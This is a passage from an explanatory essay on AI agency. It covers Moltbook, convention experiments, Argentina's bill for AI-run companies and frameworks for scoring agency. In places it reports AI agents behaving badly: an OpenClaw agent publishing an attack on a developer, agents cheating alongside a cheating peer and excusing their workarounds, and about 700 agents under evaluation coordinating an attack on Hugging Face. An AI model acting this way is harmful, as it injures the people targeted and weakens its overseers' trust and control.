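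They are also the hardest to enforce. OpenClaw is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and someone who wanted to harass people would not volunteer as a human-of-record. Shambaugh therefore wants platforms to help link agents to their operators. GitHub could, for instance, require a verified person behind every agent's account. An agent could still publish an attack elsewhere, but it would be harder for an agent to contribute to a project with nobody answerable for it.

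## Moltbook and whether AI agents can be social agents

Unlike MJ Rathbun, which quarrelled with a human, the agents on Moltbook wrote mainly for one another. They ran on the same OpenClaw software, and the forum, which opened in January 2026, had no human members. Within days the agents seemed to have founded a religion and started plotting against their owners. However, people were behind much of what happened there, and the agents had surprisingly little lasting effect on one another. Moltbook may therefore be a weaker example than it first appeared of what Floridi calls "artificial social agency", the agency of artificial agents in their social form.

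### A forum with no human members

Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January. It works much like Reddit, with members posting in topical communities called "submolts", commenting on posts and voting them up or down. Only AI agents are supposed to take part, though anyone can read the site. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* explains that an owner gives an agent a sign-up link and the agent registers itself. After that, the scaffold wakes the agent at intervals, typically of four hours or more. The agent reads some posts, may add a post or comment, and stops until the next cycle.

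By the time Meta bought the site, Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, but that figure means little. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. The data showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. One owner with a simple script could register any number of agents. The open database also let people post under any agent's name.

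Li tried to estimate how many accounts ran by themselves. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and repeated prompting by its owner should make them less regular. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours score about 0.1, while three posts in half an hour followed by a day's silence and another post score well over 1. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li counts the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

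These shares are rough, because an owner can dictate posts on a regular schedule and an agent's timing can become irregular for technical reasons. Li also found no significant link between irregular timing and promotional language or other signs of human direction in the posts. Li takes this to mean that timing and content reveal different kinds of human influence, but it could also mean that one of them doesn't reveal human influence at all.

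An outage provides better evidence for the timing measure. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. We would expect this if the owners of those accounts were often at the keyboard.

The posts that made Moltbook famous are even weaker evidence of what agents do by themselves. Li traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them, and none of the accounts was clearly autonomous. One of the most widely shared posts called for private spaces where bots could escape human observers. Sharma reports in *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'* that MIT Technology Review found a human had written it.

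Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr (Hürriyet Daily News, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents*, 2026). The forum has stayed open.

### What "social" might mean

Someone who asks whether Moltbook's agents are social could have any of four things in mind:

1. *Affecting people.* The agent changes how people live or treat one another. A rumour can do this, and so can a new railway line.
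2. *Adapting to others.* The agent changes its behaviour in response to what others do, as a starling turns when its neighbours in the flock turn.
3. *Following a norm as a norm.* The agent treats departures from the norm as wrong and not just as unusual. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this to distinguish a group's rules from its habits. If most of a town goes to the cinema on Saturdays, nobody reproaches a man for staying at home. If he jumps a queue, they do, and he would probably admit that they have a point.
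4. *Sharing an intention.* The agent does something together with others, as two people do when they carry a sofa downstairs.

They are in rough order of difficulty, and a system could manage the first without any of the others. Moltbook certainly affected people, since a cryptocurrency linked to it rose by 1,800% in a day. But owners prompted so much of the content that part of this effect was people affecting other people through their agents. If Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, the attack on Shambaugh is a clearer example of an agent affecting someone.

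### Whether the agents adapted to one another

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looks for signs that taking part in Moltbook changed the agents. The researchers collected 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments from the site's launch to 8 February. They used software to turn each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings. They could then measure whether an agent's writing became more or less similar to a given post.

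The researchers first tested whether agents learned from votes. They split each agent's posts into batches of, for example, ten, and picked out the most and least popular 30% of each batch. An agent that learned from votes should make its next batch more like the popular posts and less like the unpopular ones. On average, agents did not do this, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

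Their other test concerned comments. When an agent commented on someone else's post, they compared its own posts before and after, using about twenty on each side:

influence = average similarity to the other post afterwards − average similarity before

A positive result would suggest that the agent had picked something up from the post. The average was about zero, and the researchers got much the same result with random posts from the same day. They also published 45 posts asking for recommendations, for example of the most influential accounts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that pointed to something real.

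Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *MoltNet*, using the records of 148,000 agents over Moltbook's first month. They found that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post than before it, and interpreted this as a response to reward. The two studies are compatible, because agents can post more often without posting differently. The evidence for a response to reward is also rather weak. If an agent's most upvoted post happened to come early, most of its posts would follow it whether or not the votes had any effect.

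Feng and colleagues also found that agents strayed further from their declared characters after a popular post. But agents were straying anyway, as the average similarity of an agent's posts and comments to its own description fell from 0.509 on its first day to 0.476 by its seventh, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

Over a longer period, Moltbook's communities did develop their own ways of writing. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 submolts for about 100 days and found that their vocabularies grew apart by roughly a third on a standard measure. Long-standing members hardly changed, which suggests that agents weren't simply picking up the local way of writing. Newcomers tended to resemble a community from their first post, and those who resembled it more stayed active longer. Similarly, a jazz club's audience can become more alike without anyone's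 taste changing, because the people who prefer rock stop coming.

### The naming game

In a controlled experiment, language models adapted to one another quickly. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of between 24 and 200 agents play a naming game:

1. The experiment pairs two agents at random.
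2. Each agent chooses a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. The names have no meaning and can be single letters.
3. If the names match, both agents gain points. If not, both lose points. Each then learns what the other chose.
4. Each agent's prompt includes a record of its own last few rounds. It contains nothing about other pairs and doesn't mention that there is a larger group.

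Suppose the list contains F and Q, and agent A meets agent B in its first round. Neither has any history. A chooses F, B chooses Q, and both lose points. A's record now shows that F failed and that its partner chose Q. In its second round, A meets C, whose first round ended in a match on Q. Both therefore have a reason to choose Q. If they do, they gain points, and each has one more reason to choose Q next time. B's choice has affected how A played with C, even though B and C have never met.

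After enough rounds, nearly all the agents in a group used the same name, although none of them could see the group and nobody had told them which name to use. The groups also showed a *collective bias*. Even when single agents with no history showed no preference between two names, groups could settle on one more often than the other. The bias must have come from the way the agents reacted to their rounds. For example, a model might be slightly more likely to drop F than Q after one failure, and repeated pairings would magnify the difference. Testing the agents one at a time before they played would not reveal this bias.

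Finally, the researchers added a committed minority of agents that always chose a new name, whatever their partners did. Once this minority was large enough, the rest of the group dropped the established convention for the new name. The size needed varied widely between models and depended on how strongly the group favoured its existing name.

These agents probably adapted where Moltbook's did not because of what their prompts contained. In the naming game, every prompt included the partners' recent choices and the resulting scores, and the agent gained points by matching. On Moltbook, a vote or someone else's post could influence an agent later only if the scaffold included it in a later prompt. It is not clear how often that happened. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook's agents as having memory, while *Attraction, Not Adaptation* describes them as writing from their standing instructions and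 the current thread. Both of Li, Li and Zhou's tests also looked for changes across many later posts, so they could have missed an agent that adapted to a conversation and then kept no record of it.

A third group of agents had no lasting memory but still adapted closely to one another. In June 2026, thousands of agents being tested left notes for one another on a small public wiki. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found that newcomers copied names and wording roughly in proportion to how common each was in the text they could see. If a fifth of the recent usernames contained the word "Scout", about a fifth of the newcomers used it.

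De Marzo and colleagues could reproduce most of the group's structure with simple models of copying, including how a few pages attracted a great many agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) finds that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow many of the same statistical patterns as on human forums. The copying models are a reason not to read too much into this finding, because such patterns can arise without human-like motives. Still, copying is a way of adapting to others, so AI agents can adapt to that extent, at least while the others' behaviour is in the text they are working from.

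### From conventions to norms

A convention can exist without anyone thinking it wrong to depart from it. The philosopher David Lewis explained conventions as solutions to coordination problems that each person follows because the others do. An English driver keeps to the left for this reason and would keep to the right in France. The naming game produced conventions of this kind, because Q was worth choosing only if others chose it. An agent that chose F lost points, but the game gave its partner no way to complain, so the experiment could not have detected norms in Hart's sense.

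Moltbook allowed agents to complain about spam. On 9 February, posts trading in a token called mbc-20 made up 96% of everything published on the site. Feng and colleagues looked at communities unrelated to cryptocurrency and found 886 posts discussing the flood. They classified 305 of these as complaints, including one that read "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Sixty of the communities discussed the flood even though none of it had reached them, and half of those had at least one complaint.

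This is probably the best evidence on Moltbook that agents hold one another to norms, but it isn't very strong. As with Rathbun's post, the agents may only have been echoing complaints in human writing, and owners may have prompted some of them. The evidence would be stronger if an agent that had posted spam accepted the criticism and stopped, as Hart's queue-jumper might.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which teams of agents had a peer that cheated, was honest or stayed silent. In one set of 60 teams, 71.7% of agents cheated alongside the cheating peer, 65.0% alongside the honest one and 60.0% alongside the silent one. The cheating peer therefore seemed to increase cheating, but the honest peer did not reduce it. The three models that cheated most showed no peer influence. The agents based on GPT models never read the peer's message,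 because they submitted their work as soon as their tests passed.

Of 420 agents with a cheating peer, 332 read its message, but agents in only 9 of the 140 teams posted anything. When agents disapproved, they told the user in their final report and said nothing to the peer. Reporting a peer is also a way of upholding a norm, but reporting only to the user suggests that the agents treated the norm as something they owed to the user and not to one another. One agent told its user that its own workaround was "consistent with what other agents (Agent 2, Agent 4) reported doing". People make the same excuse when they say that everybody does it, and it only makes sense if there is a standard to be excused from. As with Rathbun's accusations, it is hard to tell whether the agent recognised such a standard or had only learned how excuses sound.

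### Doing something together

Margaret Gilbert's best-known example of a shared intention is two people out for a walk. Strangers who happen to be walking side by side can each leave whenever they like, but if two people are walking together and one leaves without a word, the other has grounds for complaint. Gilbert explains this by saying that the two have a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone.

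Bratman, whose theory of plans came up in the Bun case, explains shared intentions in terms of ordinary individual ones. When two people paint a house together, each intends that *they* paint it, each intends this partly because the other does, and all of this is common knowledge between them. They must also be willing to make their detailed plans fit together. If one wants red, the other wants blue and neither will compromise, they don't yet share an intention to paint the house together. Bratman also excludes the case of a mafioso who intends that he and another man go to New York together, but plans to get him there by throwing him into the boot of his car.

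Moltbook provides little evidence of anything like this. Two people walking together would notice if one of them stopped, but in the data that Feng and colleagues collected, pairs of agents commented on each other's posts only 2.9% of the time, and replies to replies were even rarer. If agency is a status that others grant, as Timaite and Castelle hold, then agents that so rarely answer one another grant each other little of it.

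The agents on the wiki are a harder case, because copying explains how they worded their notes better than why they left notes that would mainly help others. METR reported that, in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents under evaluation joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and used a shared message board. They may have shared an intention, or each may have pursued the same goal on its own while using what the others posted.

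Bratman's account suggests a way to tell these apart, because people who share an intention are normally prepared to help one another do their parts. Researchers could let one agent fail at its share of a harmless task and see whether another, with nothing to gain for itself, stepped in. To test for a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, they could have an agent drop out without explanation and see whether the others objected. (Whether a whole swarm could count as a single group agent, as some philosophers think a company can, is a separate matter.)

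### Degrees and kinds of social agency

In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that some AI systems are already social agents, because these systems respond to social norms and institutions and can intervene on their own in ways that change how people deal with one another. They propose examining separate aspects of agency and asking how much of each a system has. They reject what they call the threshold model, on which a single criterion or set of criteria separates agents from everything else. In their view, philosophers who use this model tend to compare machines with human adults and, when the machines fall short, conclude that there is no agency to study.

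One of Symons and Abumusab's examples is CarynAI, a chatbot version of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, which customers could talk to as a "virtual girlfriend" for a dollar a minute. In May 2023 it had about 1,000 customers. Even if all of them were satisfied and their privacy was intact, chatbots like it could still change what people expect from human partners. Another example is an assistant that Google planned to let people send to meetings in their place. An employee who sends one saves an hour, but if everyone does, there is no longer a meeting. Symons and Abumusab point out that we can easily miss such harms if we only ask whether each user is better off. Deciding that the assistant isn't really an agent would not help us foresee these harms.

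Their approach suits the evidence about AI agents fairly well, because a single answer to whether these systems are social would hide an important difference between them. The agents in the naming game quickly adapted to one another but affected nobody outside the experiment, while CarynAI could affect dating without sharing any conventions with other machines.

The main objection is that this approach treats mere influence as agency. The contraceptive pill has changed courtship and marriage far more than any chatbot, and nobody calls the pill a social agent. Symons and Abumusab can reply that they require a social agent to respond to norms and to act by itself, and the pill does neither.

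However, responding to norms can take very little. A program that translates an English letter into French has to choose between "tu" and "vous" for "you". If it picks "vous" because the letter is to a judge, it is responding to a norm of politeness without anyone telling it which word to use. But it would have picked "tu" if it had learned from texts in which people wrote to judges that way, and it does not object when users are rude. If this is enough for social agency, a lot of ordinary software has some degree of social agency.

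Symons and Abumusab could accept this and say that the translation program has social agency to a very low degree. But it is unclear what that degree would measure, because affecting people, adapting to them, following norms and sharing intentions are four different things, and it isn't obvious how much of one would make up for a lack of another. Their proposal is therefore more convincing about kinds of social agency than about degrees. The pill example also suggests that a system's effects on people should count towards its social agency only if it adapts to those people in some way. That requirement brings back a threshold, though a much lower one than the abilities of a human adult.

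## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court, even though it is not human. In 2026 Argentine President Javier Milei's government proposed a law for companies that AI agents could run day to day without employees. Milei called them "non-human corporations". If such companies become legal, an AI system could use a company's rights without a court or legislature having to decide whether the system itself is a person.

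### What the bill says

*Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), a government draft, would replace Argentina's whole companies law. Only Article 14 deals with automated companies. It defines a company as "automated" if it does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human workers for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare this in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

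An automated company still has owners. The draft defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business and share its profits and losses, and the company's statutes must identify them. These persons can be human beings or other companies. An AI agent is neither, so it could not own shares. The draft bans hidden owners and people who lend their names to others, but it lets one single-owner company own another, so there may be several companies between an automated company and its human owner.

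The company owns its assets and must use them to pay for any harm its AI systems cause. Its owners normally risk only what they have agreed to put in, and they can set that amount as low as they like. A court can make the owners or controllers pay if someone uses the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof that anyone meant to defraud. The court can also dissolve a company whose main business is criminal.

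iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company would hold the rights, duties and assets, and a program such as ChatGPT would not. Article 14 of the bill does not give legal personality to AI, although ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) describes the bill as doing so.

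It is less clear who would manage the company. In CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, corporate lawyers say the bill requires a human administrator, who may use AI to make decisions but must supervise the results. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, adds that it requires a human promoter with unlimited liability. But iProfesional cites computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires who read the version sent to the Senate as allowing boards made up entirely of AI agents. Specialists disagree about whether a company needs a human in charge, so the bill probably needs clearer wording.

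The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with digital tokens and whose rules can run automatically as software. Members would have to identify themselves. A spokesperson for the presidency told CNA that DAOs whose members want to stay anonymous could still operate outside the scheme, without its legal benefits.

### What has happened in Congress

PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) says Milei submitted the bill in May, while Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026) says June. The bill then stalled in the Senate until 11 August, when the governing party revived the committee debate (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026).

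Nine days later, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, had promised to rewrite the part on automated companies so that someone would be clearly responsible for each one. But the paper describes the new requirement as a responsible human *or legal* person, and a company is a legal person. Unless the final text requires a human somewhere in the chain, one automated company might be able to supervise another.

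Some of the government's other company reforms have gone ahead without Congress. Ámbito describes a resolution by the companies registry that lets firms have an electronic address, pursue unrelated lines of business and accept cryptocurrency as capital. Grupo La Provincia's *Los 11 temas que Milei quiere tratar antes de fin de año* (2026) lists the full agenda for the extraordinary session of Congress that Milei called for December, and the companies bill is not on it. Congress is therefore unlikely to pass the bill before 2027.

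A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also give automated companies full legal personality and limited liability, but with more conditions:

- A named human being who lives in Argentina must answer for the lawful working of the AI system. If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, the administrators and owners who allowed this become personally liable for obligations that arise during the vacancy.
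- Companies above a certain size or level of risk must insure against harm to others.
- The company must keep records that allow a court to reconstruct its important automated decisions.

This resembles the "human-of-record" that a bioethicist proposed after the OpenClaw attack, but here the owners have a strong reason to comply, because they would otherwise lose limited liability.

### Milei against Harari

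Milei presented his plan in the *Financial Times*, where he described AI agents that would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". According to tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?*, he wanted Buenos Aires to be for AI what Amsterdam was in the age of sail, a place that adapted its law to a new kind of economy.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on 7 June. Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros que marcan referentes* reports his warning that AI-run corporations could own assets, hire people, trade across borders and sue in court, with no human answerable for their actions. He also thought legal personality would give AI systems access to the financial and political system. His most specific argument, as tportal reports it, was that the threat of prison deters many people from breaking the law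 but would not deter an AI system.

Milei answered that legal personality would bring AI under control. The state can tax, supervise, penalise and close down a registered company. He said that this was no "Terminator" scenario, and he considers bad regulation that comes too early the greater danger.

One argument in Milei's favour is that companies face fines rather than prison, and a fine can influence a program that feels no fear, as long as the program takes costs into account. Suppose a company could make $1 million by breaking a rule, with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. A fine of $15 million would cost it $1.5 million on average, so a program that calculated correctly would obey the rule.

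But the company can't pay more than it has. If it has paid its profits out to its owners and has only $200,000 left, the average cost of breaking the rule falls to $20,000, however large the official fine. Human-run companies can be just as short of money, but their directors can still face prison or a ban from running a business. Harari's argument is therefore strongest against companies with few assets, and the government's draft lets owners set up companies with very little capital.

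Compulsory insurance, as in the lower-house bill, would help here. Victims could collect compensation, and insurers would have their own reason to refuse cover to a company with a reckless system.

Closing a company is also less effective when AI runs it. The company loses its bank account and contracts, which may be enough to stop the harm, but its owners could put a copy of the same program in charge of a new company the next day. A human director whose company fails may learn from the experience, and lenders may remember her.

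Pablo Serdán, a lawyer interviewed by Letra P, points out that criminal law punishes intention, so if an AI-run company defrauds its customers and no human meant it to, it is hard to say who has committed fraud. Money can't solve this problem. Milei's measures might prevent the next fraud, but they would not establish who cheated the customers.

Harari and Milei were both arguing about a company that runs without people, which the bill may not allow. If the lawyers CNA spoke to are right, Harari's prison argument is somewhat weaker, because there is a human administrator to prosecute. Milei's claim to have invented a new kind of company also looks weaker. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

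### How a company can have a view of its own

Companies are the closest precedent for giving an AI system legal standing, because they too are non-human and the law already treats them as persons. Some philosophers go further and argue that companies really are agents, and that the law does not merely pretend they are. Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this view in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent needs:

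1. *representations*, states that depict how things are;
2. *motivations*, states that specify how things should be;
3. *the capacity to act on them*, so that it steps in when things are not as its motivations specify.

They illustrate the conditions with a small robot that looks for cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright. A company meets the same conditions on a larger scale. Its accounts and market research represent its situation, its business plan sets out its goals, and its staff carry out the plan.

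List and Pettit use the *discursive dilemma* to answer the objection that a company's views are just the views of the people in it. Suppose three directors must decide whether to sell a new electric heater. They agree to sell it only if it is safe and the company has a valid licence.

| Director | Is the heater safe? | Is the licence valid? | Should the company sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
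| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| *Majority* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's views are not. The board holds, by two votes to one on each question, that the heater is safe, that the licence is valid, and that the company should not sell the heater. If the directors vote only on the last question, the company does not sell the heater, even though most directors reject each possible reason for not selling it. If they vote on the first two questions and let those answers settle the third, the company sells the heater even though most directors think it should not.

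Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for questions linked like these can do all of the following: accept any consistent opinions the members hold, give every member equal weight, settle each question in the same way using only the members' opinions on that question, and always produce complete and consistent judgments. A group that wants to be consistent must give up one of the other requirements. The directors did this when they let two answers determine the third. The company's judgment then depends on what the members think, but we can't determine it by counting how many of them agree with it.

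A sceptic might rightly say that the directors still did everything, since they voted and chose the procedure, and that Bruno could have got his way by pretending to think the heater unsafe. But if the heater sets fire to someone's house, it can be difficult to blame the directors for the decision. Bruno and Carla both thought the company shouldn't sell it, and Ana may have relied on a safety test that looked sound. List and Pettit conclude that holding only individuals responsible may sometimes leave less responsibility than the harm seems to call for, so we should hold the company responsible as well.

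### List's comparison with AI

In a 2021 paper, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argued that AI systems raise many of the same questions as companies. Both can pursue goals and affect society without being human, so we have to ask whether the people behind them are always responsible or whether the entity itself could be. He applied the conditions for responsibility that he and Pettit had given for groups. An agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if the choice is morally significant and the agent has both the understanding and evidence to judge the options and the control to choose between them.

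The heater company meets these conditions fairly easily. Its choice could hurt people, it has safety reports and staff who understand why hurting customers is wrong, and it can cancel the launch.

If an AI agent ran the same company, the choice would be just as significant. The agent would usually have control too, although it would lose it if someone took it over with a prompt injection. The condition about understanding is harder. A language model can generate a good explanation of why it is wrong to sell dangerous heaters, but, as with the agents' notes in the Bun rewrite, the explanation may not give its real reasons. Floridi would say that the model understands nothing in any case. If he is right, and List's condition requires understanding in that sense, artificial agents can act but are never fit to be held responsible.

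List proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if designers have built them to work as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to somebody else. The Argentine draft transfers liability to the company, and the lower-house bill adds a human being. Neither requires the AI system to be capable of moral judgment, which seems sensible as long as nobody has a reliable test for it.

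List was more cautious about rights. He thought an AI system, like a company, might hold limited legal rights. But he reserved a stronger moral status for conscious systems, a possibility he considered very hypothetical.

### Where the comparison breaks down

If the directors of the heater company didn't want to sell the heater, they can't be blamed for wanting to, but they can be blamed for other things, such as not commissioning another safety test or not changing the voting procedure. Carla, who thought the heater was dangerous, could have warned the public. When we hold an ordinary company responsible, we can usually also ask what its people should have done differently, and they can feel ashamed, resign or apologise.

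Suppose the board consists of three AI agents. If they have different instructions, they could vote as Ana, Bruno and Carla did, and the board would face the same dilemma. It would have a judgment of its own in List and Pettit's sense, but we couldn't blame its members unless they met the conditions for responsibility themselves. In that respect, the company would differ from every company that has existed so far. It could still be an agent, because List and Pettit's three conditions don't involve blame.

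If a single agent made all the decisions, the comparison with groups would be weaker still. There would be no votes to combine, so the company's judgment would be the same as the program's. The discursive dilemma would then give us no reason to count the company as an additional agent, and the company would be more like a legal form that the program used.

Even if AI ran the company, people would still found it, choose the system and take the profits. If the bill requires a human administrator, she would be an obvious person to blame, but she is useful only if she can supervise. The agent that ran Andon Market claimed to make dozens of decisions a day in one small shop, and someone listed as the administrator of 500 automated companies could hardly check any of their decisions. The law could make her liable anyway, which would discourage people from taking on more companies than they could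 watch. But she would then be more like an insurer than like Carla, who could have stopped the launch by changing one colleague's mind.

An automated company might respond to blame in a limited way. After a court ruling, an agent could record what went wrong and change its policy, perhaps more thoroughly than many human managers would. For regulators, such changes may be the main point of holding a company responsible, but a customer who lost her house might also want someone to be sorry.

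### Other routes and refusals

Argentina was not the first place where someone saw that company law could give AI systems legal powers. In articles from the mid-2010s, the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how an AI system might come to control a company with no members at all, using the flexible rules for limited liability companies in the United States:

1. A person sets up a company and becomes its only member.
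2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She gives the company the program and some money.
4. She leaves, and the agreement provides for the company to continue without her.

The program would then control something that can own property and make contracts, although no law defines the program as a person. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many state laws dissolve a company that goes too long without members. The Argentine draft is less radical than Bayern's scheme in this respect, since it defines a company by the persons who contribute to it. Current Argentine law also does not provide for a company without persons, as El Cronista notes.

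The European Parliament considered a more direct route in February 2017, when it passed a resolution asking the European Commission to look into a special legal status for robots in the long run. At least the most sophisticated robots could then be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The idea met strong opposition from researchers and lawyers, and the Commission did not take it up. In 2020 the Parliament itself said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

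Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published one of the best-known objections to making robots legal persons in 2017. They accepted that legislators *could* do so, because the law can give legal personality to almost anything, but argued that it would be a mistake. People could use robots as shields, leaving a machine with no money liable for harm from which they had profited. And if a robot violated someone's rights on its own, the victim might win in court and still get nothing.

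A supporter of Milei's bill could reply that limited companies have shielded people in this way for centuries, and that most countries think the benefits are worth it. But courts can sometimes hold a company's owners personally liable. The Argentine draft keeps that power, which remains useful as long as the court can find a human owner with some money. Bayern's company without members would have no owner to hold liable.

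Several American states have ruled out legal personality for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also denies it to plants, bodies of water and the weather, which suggests that legislators were thinking of campaigns for the rights of nature as well as of AI.

According to CNA, Utah has also set up a legal framework for businesses to experiment with AI. These policies are compatible, because under a ban on AI personhood a company can still be a person and its owners can still let an AI agent make its decisions. A similar ban in Argentina would not affect Article 14, because the article recognises only the company as a person.

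## How the cases compare on the dimensions of agency

Several writers describe agency as a profile with a separate score for each dimension, because a case can score high on one and low on another. A company could hold rights even if the program running it were not an agent at all, and MJ Rathbun did a good deal of damage without any legal standing. AlphaGo was superb at pursuing one goal but could do nothing else, while Claudius did many kinds of task, often badly.

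### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions:

1. *Goal-directedness.* A system has a minimal degree of this if we can predict or understand it better by supposing that it aims at something. Bacteria and chess programs qualify. A pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it keeps seeking. At the higher level, a system works out what each action would lead to and how good that would be, and chooses accordingly.
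2. *Autonomy.* A minimally autonomous system starts its own behaviour. A television does not, and neither does ChatGPT, which waits for a prompt. A highly autonomous system also learns a lot from its surroundings and can develop goals that its designer did not give it, as cats do.
3. *Efficacy.* This is direct influence on the world. A system has none if a person must carry out whatever it suggests. It has low efficacy if it acts under supervision or only in a virtual world, and high efficacy if it acts on the physical world without help or monitoring.
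4. *Planning.* The minimum is having learned to value something for what it makes possible later, as when a Go program gives up a stone. Systems that can plan further ahead score higher.
5. *Intentionality*, or acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system can do this if it has beliefs that it can combine and correct, and can also consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether simpler systems could act for reasons in some other way.

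None of the five dimensions requires consciousness, and researchers can study all of them. To distinguish goals from habits, for example, psychologists teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing to it. If the rat presses less, it was pressing to get the food, and if it carries on as before, it was pressing out of habit. One could test a shopping agent in a similar way by letting it come across a message, while it is buying a kettle, in which the user says that her old one is working again. An agent that kept track of what the purchase was for would stop and check with her.

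Dung still sets a low threshold for agency. A robot that moved at random could start by itself and knock over a vase, but its independence would serve no purpose. He concludes that anything without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. He also holds that one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise, we can only compare them one dimension at a time.

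One objection is that Dung assumes from the start that machines could be agents. He defends the assumption as useful because an account that ruled machines out could not describe how they differ from one another. Soto and Sonnenschein, who think that only living things have agency, could accept every score and still deny that the scores measure agency.

### Four dimensions for regulators

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted a scheme that would help governments decide how closely to watch a system. They use four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5, and adapted their scale for autonomy from one for self-driving cars. Three of the scales run as follows:

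| Score | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Has no goal, so is not an agent | Cannot do any task |
| 1 | Does one task by itself | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one speciality, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters related tasks, such as board games |
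| 3 | Does most tasks but needs a person for critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that call for different abilities |
| 4 | Does everything by itself in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Needs no oversight at all | Can also generate its own goals without limit | Does every cognitive task that humans do |

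Their fourth dimension, efficacy, depends on how much a system can change and where it acts. A system that only observes gets a score of 0, and one with limited effects in a simulated world gets 1. The score rises by one for each step from limited to intermediate to comprehensive effects. It also rises by one for each step from a simulated world, to a setting where people carry out the system's suggestions, to the physical world. A self-driving car with intermediate effects on real roads therefore scores 4.

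Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published four profiles:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

By Dung's rule, Claude has more agency here than AlphaGo or ChatGPT-3.5. Neither Claude nor the car ranks higher overall, because the car is more autonomous and effective but Claude can do more kinds of things. These systems are now old, but their profiles still illustrate the method. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile can change when someone gives the same model new tools or memory, or deploys it differently.

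The two accounts disagree about ChatGPT's autonomy because they use the word to mean different things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT a 2 because it composes its answers without step-by-step guidance, while Dung says it lacks even minimal autonomy because it never starts by itself. The accounts also include different dimensions. Dung doesn't score generality, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't score acting for reasons. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* uses eight dimensions. A system can therefore look more or less like an agent depending on which dimensions are used.

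### The six systems side by side

The table below compares the cases on Dung's dimensions. His remarks about AlphaGo and other game-playing systems support the three entries marked †. The other 27 are original judgements that apply his definitions to the facts of each case. Others could reasonably disagree with many of them.

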